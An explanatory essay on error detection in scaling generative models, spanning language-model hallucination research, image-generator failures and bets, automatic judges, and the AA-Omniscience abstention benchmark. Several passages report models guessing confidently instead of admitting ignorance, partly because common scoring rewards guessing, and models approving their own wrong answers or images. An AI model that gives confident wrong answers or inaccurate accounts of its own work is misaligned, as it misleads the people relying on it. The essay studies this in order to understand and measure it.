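# Do generative models still need to detect their own errors as they scale?

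## The two views, and what "necessary" means here

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, code or other material on request. The best-known kind, large language models, write text one fragment at a time, having learned from an enormous body of writing which fragments tend to follow which. Over the past decade, developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means training with more computing power ("compute"), more data or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models make fewer mistakes, but they still make some, and their wrong answers are usually as fluent as their right ones.

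People can draw opposite conclusions from this. On the scaling view, error detection matters less with each generation of models because the error rate (the share of outputs, or of steps, that are wrong) is falling. On the distinct-capabilities view, understanding a request and recognising one's own failure to fulfil it are separate abilities, and scaling may produce the first without the second.

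### Alexander and Marcus on GPT-2 and GPT-3

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, argued in public about how scaling affects the mistakes these models make. Marcus had published lists of simple prompts that OpenAI's models completed incorrectly. When GPT-2 was given a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave a total of five. GPT-3, its much larger successor, wrote "You are now dead" when asked to continue a story in which a thirsty person stirs a little grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it.

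For Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander gave the same prompts to a later version of GPT-3. It correctly answered five to seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks, and scored four and a half out of six on those the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander saw a pattern in which Marcus finds a flaw and a bigger model fixes it within a year or two. He expected the same of image generators, and had a bet with a reader about them.

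In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that the chance of a right answer to any given prompt had gone up, but denied that the underlying problem, the lack of a model of how the world works, had changed at all. He offered to bet that he and his collaborator Ernest Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. He also passed on a good objection from Davis. Alexander had rerun only the prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could not have seen whether the new version failed on prompts the old one got right. These models also answer partly at random. If two identical models each get any prompt right half the time, the second will seem to fix about half of the first one's failures. Davis tried the full set of questions behind the GPT-3 list and found a more modest improvement, because the newer model corrected some old errors but also missed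 some questions that the older one had answered correctly.

Alexander turned the bet down in a second post on Astral Codex Ten, because he also expected Marcus to find many failures. He gave a 66% chance that some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030. Their remaining disagreement was about what understanding is. Alexander suspected that enough pattern-matching becomes understanding, though he called himself close to 50-50 on this. Marcus answered in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that the failures were evidence but not proof, that some abilities improve with scale while others do not, and that the odds of the field needing a new approach were about 90%.

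Alexander predicted that particular mistakes would go away, and Marcus predicted that others would turn up. Neither argued that error detection would become unnecessary. Falling error rates make checking less important only if the harm done by errors shrinks along with their frequency, and neither of them claimed that it does.

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic came close to drawing the inference in March 2026, for a limited range of work. In his system, one copy of Claude wrote software and another, the evaluator, clicked through the running program looking for faults. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught real problems throughout. With the stronger Opus 4.6, it became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks that the model now handled reliably alone. It still helped at the edge of what the model could do, so Rajasekaran kept it as a single pass at the end of each run. The usability consultant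 Jakob Nielsen takes a similar position. His *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* recommends that teams building complex products wait for better models, since false statements become rarer as models grow. The software engineer Addy Osmani no longer tells programmers to read every line of AI-written code, as he once did. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), he moves error detection elsewhere but still wants some review of every change and a person who owns the decision to ship it.

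Making fewer errors is also not the same as getting better at spotting them. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) split the scaling hypothesis in two. In the weak version, a model's prediction error on unseen data falls as a power law of training compute: error = *a* × compute^*k*, where *k* is negative. They cite values of *k* from −0.07 to −0.35. At −0.1, ten times the compute reduces the error by about a fifth. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities emerge as the error falls. They object that the strong version does not predict which abilities will emerge, or when. Recognising one's own mistakes could be one of these abilities, and we cannot predict when a model will gain it from the fall in error alone.

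### Why generating and judging might come apart

The distinct-capabilities argument begins with what training rewards. A language model first learns to predict text. In post-training, developers then shape its behaviour, including whether it admits doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average and declining to answer scores zero, so a developer chasing high scores will end up with a model that always guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the human raters whose preferences steer post-training often favour confident answers over hedged ones. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*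 (2026), Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, calls the resulting systems "plausibility engines" and is not reassured by the fact that they make fewer false statements.

This better explains why models don't express uncertainty than why they would lack it. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is accurate, and they propose changing how tests are scored. If they are right, different incentives would solve part of the problem without a change in model size.

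The next step in the argument is that a system that produces its output in one pass has no stage at which it inspects the result. Image generators were the clearest case. To compare generation with understanding, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) used Midjourney to draw pictures and other models to answer questions about them, because the strongest programs for the two tasks were typically separate. Language models fit the description less well. They choose each new word based on the words before it, and developers can give them inference-time compute (computation spent while answering, for example on long reasoning before the final answer), so they can go back over a draft. This step therefore applies to single-pass generation much more than to large models in general.

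Then there is the knowledge gap. A model that has absorbed "Sydney" as the capital of Australia will write Sydney, and will approve Sydney on inspection, because the same false belief does both jobs. Kalai and colleagues turned a version of this into a theorem. Take any language model after its initial training and convert it into a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. Test the classifier on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. Then

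error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that could plausibly be made, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that they expect to be small after initial training. Birthdays show how it works. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If nothing in the training data lets the classifier beat a coin toss on some group of people, its misclassification rate there is about one half, and nearly everything the model generates about their birthdays will be wrong. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, one should expect false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions.

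Missing knowledge cannot explain every error in judging answers, though. In one example from *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), GPT-4 gives a wrong answer and then marks it correct, as a knowledge gap would predict. In another, GPT-4 knows enough to answer correctly but then marks the same answer wrong.

*The Generative AI Paradox* has the more systematic evidence. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against people on 13 language datasets, asking both to write answers and to pick the right answer from a list. On ten of the 13, at least one of the models beat the humans at writing and lost to them at picking. In a news-summary task, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. This is strong evidence that the models' balance of abilities differs from people's. But the paper's hypothesis is that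 models judge worse than *people who generate equally well*, so a model can fit it and still judge better than it generates, as the paper's own image models did. Two models from the same period also can't establish what happens as models grow.

### Why a better generator might be a better judge

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes, for example, that a sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

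The theorem about birthdays also supports this reply, because it implies that a model with a low error rate must contain a classifier with a low misclassification rate. If the model's error rate is 1% and the two correction terms are near zero, the classifier misjudges at most about 0.5% of the test statements. However, the classifier is a threshold on the model's probabilities, which may differ from what the model writes when someone asks it whether a statement is true. The errors in the test are also chosen at random, whereas the errors a model makes tend to be ones it gives a high probability.

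Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them after every round of training. The models learned to confirm a fact, and to reject a false version of it, before they could produce it. The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The gap generally closes once a model has learned a fact thoroughly. When the researchers retrained the models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. The main tests used candidate answers supplied by the experimenters, so they show that models can judge other people's claims, but not that they can catch their own mistakes.

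*Mind the Gap* (2024) found that, with some checking methods, the relative gain from having a model verify its own answers grew steadily with training compute. With nearly every method, the smallest models gained nothing, even though they could answer a fair number of the questions. This directly supports the reply, but only for some methods.

### What a check can do

"Catching a mistake" covers several abilities. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 = 340, plus 17 × 4 = 66, giving 406. *Error detection* is noticing that 406 is wrong, which is possible from the last digits alone because 7 × 4 is 28, so the answer must end in 8. *Error localisation* is finding that the mistake is in 17 × 4. *Error correction* is replacing 66 with 68 and getting 408. A model can also correct an error without detecting it, by redoing the whole calculation and happening to get it right.

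*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) suggests that a model can fix errors it doesn't flag. On school-level word problems, Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% of its own wrong solutions, yet fixed 29% when the prompt asked it to check and correct them. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% and fixed 27%. The models are old and the study is small. Li also tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%, and GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to do so. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also separates detection, localisation and correction, and reports that larger models localise errors more precisely when they reason in discrete steps. Its self-correction gains of 15–31% relied on an oracle, an outside check that is always right about whether an answer is correct, to detect the errors.

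Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that answers 100 questions, states 80% confidence each time and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help find the 20 errors because they are all the same. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A model that reports 99% on its 50 right answers and 98% on its 50 wrong ones is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is 1.0, and a cut-off between the two scores will catch every error. Error detection therefore depends on discrimination, while calibration helps a person decide how far to trust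 the model in general.

The *detection rate* is the share of errors that a check flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it flags. *Self-monitoring* means that a model tracks whether its output is right, during or after producing it. An *external verifier* is a check outside the generating model, such as a second model, a test suite, a proof checker or a person. In AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, the *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly; the rest are partial answers or abstentions. A model that gives 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones and abstains ten times has an error rate of 30% and a hallucination rate of 75%.

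### Counting the errors that get through

Whether anyone needs error detection is partly a matter of arithmetic:

missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

With 1,000 outputs, 10% of them wrong and half the errors detected, 50 slip through. Cut the error rate to 1% and keep everything else the same, and the number is five. That is the scaling view at its most persuasive. But people tend to use a better tool more. With 10,000 outputs, 1% errors and half of them detected, 50 slip through again, and the distinct-capabilities view has its answer: a tenfold improvement in the model has bought no reduction in the errors that reach the world. (A long task of many dependent steps raises the count in a similar way, within a single job.)

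Both examples hold the detection rate at one half, but it may change as models improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. Better solvers were generally better judges, but the errors of stronger models were harder to catch. One fixed judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues observed that strong models tend to make a mistake early and then reason from it consistently, while weak ones contradict themselves. If 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors and the judge catches 68%, 32 get through. If a better model makes only 40 errors and the judge catches 17%, 33 get through. With this judge, the error rate has to fall by more than 61% before the number of missed errors falls. A judge that improved alongside the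 generator would do better, so the calculation shows a risk of keeping the same judge, not a general effect of scaling.

Rarer errors also change what a flag is worth. Take a check that catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct outputs, and apply it to 10,000 outputs:

| Error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
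| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |

The check is equally good in both rows. But when errors are rare, there are so many correct outputs that even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real catches. Bringing the second row back to 64% would require cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

This calculation is the best practical argument for the scaling view. Suppose that reviewing a flagged output always settles whether it is wrong. At a 10% error rate, reviewers go through about 1.6 flags for each error they find. At 1% they go through 7.2, and may reasonably switch the check off, much as Rajasekaran found his evaluator not worth running on easy tasks. Whether they should depends on how many reviews it is worth doing to catch one error. If it is worth fewer than 7.2, as it would be for a clumsy sentence in a chat, the check is a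 waste. If it is worth a thousand, as it might be for a wrong drug dose, the check is still worth having. That case also supports the distinct-capabilities view, because the rarer errors are, the better a check must tell them from correct outputs to keep the number of reviews manageable. A check is "necessary" in this sense when stopping the errors it would catch is worth more than the effort of checking.

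This arithmetic doesn't require the generating model to detect its own errors. An external verifier with the same detection and false alarm rates is just as useful, and may be easier to get. Rajasekaran found it far more practical to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Self-monitoring is necessary only where an outside check is missing or takes too much work, as it can for Wei's essay, which takes longer to fact-check than to write.

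## Image generators: from DALL-E 2's mistakes to models that inspect their pictures

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, turned written descriptions into pictures. It usually drew the right things but often combined them wrongly. For *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a user called Swimmer963 spent days testing its strengths and weaknesses. When a prompt just listed eight objects, such as a lamp, a rug and a desk, DALL-E 2 consistently drew at least seven of them. When a prompt described two people, it mixed up their ages and hair colours. It could draw Captain America or Iron Man alone, but blended them when asked for both. A request for a dress made of Kermit the Frog toys produced a Kermit toy wearing a dress. It couldn't spell, apart from the word STOP on a stop sign. Image generators of the time were also bad at counting, and Google listed better counting among the improvements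 in Imagen, a rival it announced in May 2022.

The main cause was the way DALL-E 2 processed prompts. It used CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, to condense each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is the same length however complicated the prompt is. A second model then drew the picture from those numbers. OpenAI's own paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), reports that DALL-E 2 was worse at giving two cubes different colours than GLIDE, an OpenAI generator that didn't draw from CLIP embeddings. The researchers also converted existing pictures into CLIP embeddings and had the second model redraw them. The copies mixed up which object had which attribute, so the information was lost before drawing began. The researchers suspected that the embedding loses spelling too.

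No part of DALL-E 2 compared the finished picture with the prompt. CLIP would not have helped much as a checker, because it would have missed the same errors. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) found that CLIP recognised colours and shapes in simple artificial pictures but did no better than chance at matching them to the right objects.

### Gwern's forecast

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Swimmer963 that developers could fix these faults with existing techniques. In *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, he blames CLIP for the jumbled scenes. It gave the drawing model "the wrong blueprint", and the drawing model had no way to go back. CLIP learns by telling pictures apart, but it rarely has to distinguish two pictures that contain the same objects in different arrangements, so its training does little to teach it how a red box on a blue box differs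 from a blue box on a red one. The part of CLIP that read prompts was also tiny, with about 60 million parameters, and had learned language only from short captions. Gwern expected that replacing it with a proper language model would remove many kinds of errors.

He pointed out that the first DALL-E and some much smaller models had spelled better, so the problem had to be specific to DALL-E 2. He suspected CLIP, a shortage of training pictures with text in them, and the way such models receive words in multi-letter chunks that hide the individual letters.

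Imagen soon gave him some support. He thought its main change was relying less on CLIP and more on a much larger text encoder (the part of a generator that processes the prompt). In 2023 he added that most researchers now agreed that rendering text in images was simply a matter of scale. In mid-2026 he noted that several generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, could render large amounts of text accurately, and that people had largely forgotten the problem. None of the fixes he proposed involved inspecting the finished picture.

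### The bet

Scott Alexander's bet with a reader, made in the same month as his exchange with Marcus, put a similar forecast to the test. The reader, Vitor, thought that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that a true solution might require solving AI in general. They staked $100 on five prompts:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth (stained glass)
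- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat (oil painting)
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail (digital art)
- an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick (3D render)
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball (pixel art)

On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one or more of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern would settle disputes.

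Alexander claimed to have won the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly, with robots in place of people because Google did not let it draw humans. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI outputs, accepted only the cat. It found no bell on any llama's tail and no recognisable farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

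In January 2024, Surge AI tested two newer generators, with five people rating the pictures. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures matched its prompt. DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts, one fewer than Alexander needed, with nine of its ten cat pictures and two of its ten farmer pictures correct. On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five right on the first try and that Gwern ruled in his favour.

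The win condition was more generous than it may look. If a generator gets a prompt right with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten pictures is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. That is about a half when *p* is 7%, and 89% when *p* is 20%, the rate at which DALL-E 3 drew the farmer correctly. DALL-E 3 passed that prompt even though eight of its ten pictures were wrong, and a person had to look through them to find a good one. In effect, the bet tested the generator together with an external verifier. GPT-4o's first-try successes are much better evidence that the generator itself improved.

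Checking the pictures was hard even for people. Alexander and Surge AI disagreed about two of Imagen's five prompts. To decide on two doubtful astronaut pictures from DALL-E 3, Surge AI asked people who did not know the prompt to describe them. In one picture, they saw a fox floating in front of the astronaut rather than held by it. In the other, one person saw a cherry coming out of the fox's mouth where there should have been lipstick.

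Alexander also found that GPT-4o couldn't draw a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a red basketball under its arm and, on its shoulder, a raven carrying a key. He expects models to handle such requests once they can draw part of a picture, check the prompt, and then draw the rest.

### A second model as judge

A vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture, can do some of this checking automatically. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) measured how well. They used users' complaints to list 27 failure modes, such as wrong colours, distorted limbs and garbled text, and wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke each one. Five open generators (Flux and four versions of Stable Diffusion, or SD) produced the pictures, and people marked whether each picture had the fault. The table gives the percentage of pictures that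 passed.

| Failure mode | Flux | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SD XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on the right objects | 93 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Spatial relations | 50 | 23 | 17 | 23 | 10 |
| Short text | 64 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| Long text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting several objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 27 | 51 | 40 | 31 | 24 | 21 |

These models show how unevenly generators improve, although they are not the leading models of 2026. Four of the five had almost stopped mixing up colours but still could not count. In a separate counting test, Flux succeeded 66% of the time with one object, 10% with two and 3% with three.

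The automatic judge works in three steps. A language model turns the prompt into a question about the likely fault, such as how many dogs there are if the prompt was "three dogs". A vision-language model answers the question from the picture, and the language model then compares the answer with the prompt. Like Surge AI's blind descriptions, this method avoids asking the vision-language model whether the picture shows what someone wanted. For some failure modes, the vision-language models did worse when they saw the original prompt, because they tended to confirm it.

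On prompts that some generators got right and others got wrong, the judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, an earlier method that estimates how well a picture matches the whole prompt. In one example, five generators drew a person hitting a sand-covered drum, but only one showed the sand flying off, as the prompt required. FineGRAIN picked out that picture. VQAScore ranked two wrong ones above it, and a CLIP-based score put it last.

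Still, 67.4% is a modest result. People rejected about two thirds of all the pictures in the dataset, so a judge that rejected every one would agree with them about 67% of the time, though probably less often on the narrower set of prompts behind the 67.4% figure. Agreement also combines the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The judge came close to human performance on counting and long text, but no picture in the main test passed in either category, so those scores don't measure false alarms. On surreal scenes it disagreed with people more than half the time. The vision-language models also often overlooked distorted bodies, and sometimes explained them away as optical illusions.

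Hayes and colleagues suggest rerunning a generator until the judge approves a picture. Suppose a judge catches 75% of wrong pictures and wrongly rejects 25% of right ones. If the generator is right 20% of the time, then out of 100 pictures the judge approves 15 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 57% of the approved pictures are wrong. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the same judge cuts the share of wrong pictures from 10% to 3.6%. A false alarm here only means generating another picture, whereas in the earlier example it used up a reviewer's time. A mediocre automatic check can therefore remain worth running as errors become rarer, provided that the errors of better generators are no harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues found that better generators' errors were harder to spot in mathematical solutions.

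### Can a model see faults in its own pictures?

*The Generative AI Paradox* had to compare separate programs for drawing and for answering questions. Researchers can now give both tasks to a single model, called a unified multimodal model.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, had six of these models draw pictures and then asked each one whether its picture matched the prompt. The models often rejected their own pictures, and VILA-U rejected 58% of its pictures on one set of tasks. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, agreed with between half and all of the rejections, depending on the model and the difficulty of the task. In these cases the models could recognise faults they could not avoid, the reverse of what the distinct-capabilities view leads one to fear. *UniCorn* (2026) describes the same gap. But the agreement figure covers only rejected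 pictures, so a model that rejected one obvious failure and approved fifty subtle ones would still score 100%.

In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked BAGEL, a unified model, for a picture of a hand holding scissors, with both casting a shadow on a wall. The shadow came out wrong, but when they asked BAGEL to verify the picture, it praised the result, including the shadow. They then told it that the picture contained mistakes and asked what they were, and it identified the shadow. BAGEL could evidently detect the problem, but the first question did not elicit this. However, a model told to find faults may also find them in good pictures, so the second question is useful only if someone already knows there is an error.

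A more specific question can help without giving the answer away. Huang and colleagues took two pictures for a prompt about a tree partly hiding a bench, one right and one wrong, and used another model, Qwen3-VL, to score them. It gave both the same overall score, 0.848. When asked whether the tree partly hides the bench, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.914 for the right picture and 0.592 for the wrong one. The question separates the two pictures, but a 50% cut-off would still accept the wrong one, so a suitable cut-off has yet to be worked out.

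Sometimes no question about the picture will lead a model to notice its error. *Unison* (2026), a benchmark for unified models, gives the example of a model that looks at a picture of five people, counts six, and then draws six. The drawing matches the model's count, but both are wrong, and the benchmark scores such cases zero. The model that writes Sydney as Australia's capital and then approves its answer makes the same kind of error in text.

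*GIR-Bench* (2025) tested whether models could draw a subject, such as New York's *Charging Bull* statue, from an indirect description. Some identified the subject correctly in words but drew it wrongly, because only a narrow connection joins the part that reasons to the part that draws. An inspection might catch this error, but redrawing through the same connection may repeat it. *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (Zhang, 2026) had models describe a picture, redraw it from their description and answer questions about the new version. Even strong models often struggled, though a wrong answer could have come from a poor description or drawing as easily as from poor inspection.

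Training can narrow the gap. Han and colleagues had two models generate several images for each prompt, then trained the models on the images they approved. Without outside help, the models' scores on a test of combining objects and attributes rose by up to 20%. They also became better judges. When a model's verdict changed after training, the new verdict usually matched Qwen's. This supports the idea that a better generator is a better judge, although the improvement came from extra training, not a larger model.

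Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL to criticise a picture and draw it again, using other models to judge the results. A language model split each prompt into yes-or-no questions, a vision-language model answered them about the new picture, and BAGEL received a reward based on the answers. If the new picture was no better than the old one, the attempt got the lowest reward in its group, which discouraged pointless changes. With one round of revision after drawing, the trained model scored 83.9% on TIIF-Bench, a test of following instructions, 5.8 points more than the original BAGEL. The gain comes from both better first drafts and revision.

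### The commercial models of 2026

Leading image generators now reason before they draw, and some seem to inspect the result. Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)* describes a "Thinking" process in Nano Banana Pro that refines the composition before it generates the picture. CometAPI, a reseller, mentions interim images, and MindStudio, another outside vendor, says the model uses up to two "thought images" to find and correct common faults.

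ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, has an optional thinking mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), this mode adds reasoning and tools such as web search. The model can also double-check its output, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). But OpenAI warned that very dense textures and detailed diagrams may need additional review, PetaPixel reported in *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026).

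None of these descriptions measures how much planning, inspecting or revising adds to accuracy. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), about the version released in September, OpenAI promises more reliable edits and up to 50% less waiting, but gives no accuracy figures and does not mention checking pictures against the prompt. Alessio and Segaran (2026) also emphasize precise editing in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, about Google's newest model. An informative experiment would be to run one model on many hard prompts with thinking on and off. The Decoder tried both modes of Images 2.0 on a single elaborate prompt (a monkey with a pink banana sitting on a tiger), and both did well. One prompt is weak evidence, but the result fits Rajasekaran's experience that a check adds little on tasks the generator already handles.

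People make more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's image models. If 1% of them departed from the prompt, more than 30 million pictures a week would be faulty. For most of these, the person who asked for the picture can easily spot the error, such as a llama without the requested bell on its tail. But they may not know enough to notice a wrong label on an anatomical diagram.

### Encoder, scale or checking?

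For the mixed-up attributes, I would be wrong to credit size alone: the text encoder probably mattered most.

 

OpenAI's comparison of DALL-E 2 with GLIDE and Imagen's quick improvement both suggest this, and the FineGRAIN scores also hint at it. SD XL uses only CLIP encoders to process prompts, while SD 3 Medium adds T5, a larger language model from Google. Their overall averages are close, at 21% and 24%, but SD XL puts colours on the right objects 40% of the time and SD 3 Medium 97%. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) still reports attributes leaking between objects in a system that depends on CLIP.

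Scale seems to have helped more with rendering text. SD 3.5 Large and SD 3.5 Medium, two models from the same family that differ mainly in size, perform almost equally on colours, but the larger one renders short text correctly twice as often. Google's Parti, with 20 billion parameters, also did well where DALL-E 2 was weak, and Gwern noted that its developers had mostly just made it bigger. Scale and better text encoders overlap as explanations, since a better encoder is often a larger one.

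Alexander's win probably had little to do with models checking their pictures as they answer. GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes the year before Images 2.0, which OpenAI called its first image model with thinking capabilities. On those prompts the scaling view was right, because the errors went away without the model learning to inspect its work. Checking during training is harder to rule out. Han and colleagues lowered their models' error rates by having them reject bad pictures, and a company that did the same would get a more accurate generator with no visible checker. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 adds thinking and better text rendering* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its accuracy came from error detection during training.

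## Factual questions: knowing more and admitting ignorance

Someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so an error is harder for them to spot than one in a picture of a llama. But unlike DALL-E 2, a language model can abstain by saying "I don't know". Abstaining is a simple form of self-monitoring, and researchers can count how often a model does it. With more effort, they can also work out whether it abstains on the questions it would have got wrong.

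### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark called AA-Omniscience for this purpose. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions in 42 topics across business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the unclear ones. For example, it dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depended on one particular document. To make sure the questions were hard, the company also tried them on models from many developers.

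Models answer from memory, without web search. They are told to give just the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits ignorance counts as not attempted even if it also names two candidates and one of them is right. "1.5" counts as incorrect when the answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, so some "hallucinations" in the results are not invented answers.

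A correct answer earns one point, an incorrect one loses a point, and partial answers and abstentions earn nothing:

score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A model that has a chance *q* of being right gains *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer when it is more than 50% sure and abstain when it is less sure.

Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy (the share of all questions it answers correctly) and its hallucination rate, which covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. To find the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, one has to combine the two:

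wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model with 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88% therefore answers about 40% of the questions wrongly.

### Bigger models knew more but did not guess less

In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly but scored lower because they guessed more.

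Jackson and colleagues also compared open-weight models (those that anyone can download) by size, since their parameter counts are public. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which outscored larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Size and accuracy are linked strongly enough that when Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, mainly through higher accuracy, Artificial Analysis (2026) speculated that it might be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

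In a 2024 Nature paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported that newer models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families avoided fewer questions than older ones and gave more wrong answers instead. Those models are now several generations old.

The table shows approximate counts per 1,000 questions, based on Artificial Analysis' percentages for the original benchmark. The last column gives right answers as a share of all right and wrong answers.

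| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% | 160 | 218 | 622 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 81% | 390 | 494 | 116 | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 48% | 360 | 307 | 333 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 540 | 405 | 55 | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 654 | 220 | 126 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 672 | 238 | 90 | 74% |
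| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 630 | 189 | 181 | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 500 | 75 | 425 | 87% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in the first results, less than a third of GPT-5's, because it answered few questions. When it answered, it was right slightly less often than GPT-5.

These questions are much harder than most that people ask, and models in everyday use can often search the web, so the counts greatly overstate how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. They are still useful for comparing models.

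### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and found that it knew more than Fable 5, with accuracy rising from 65.4% to 67.2%. It also abstained less, and its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers therefore rose from 22.0% of all questions (0.346 × 0.636) to 23.8% (0.328 × 0.726). Because right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points, the score did not change.

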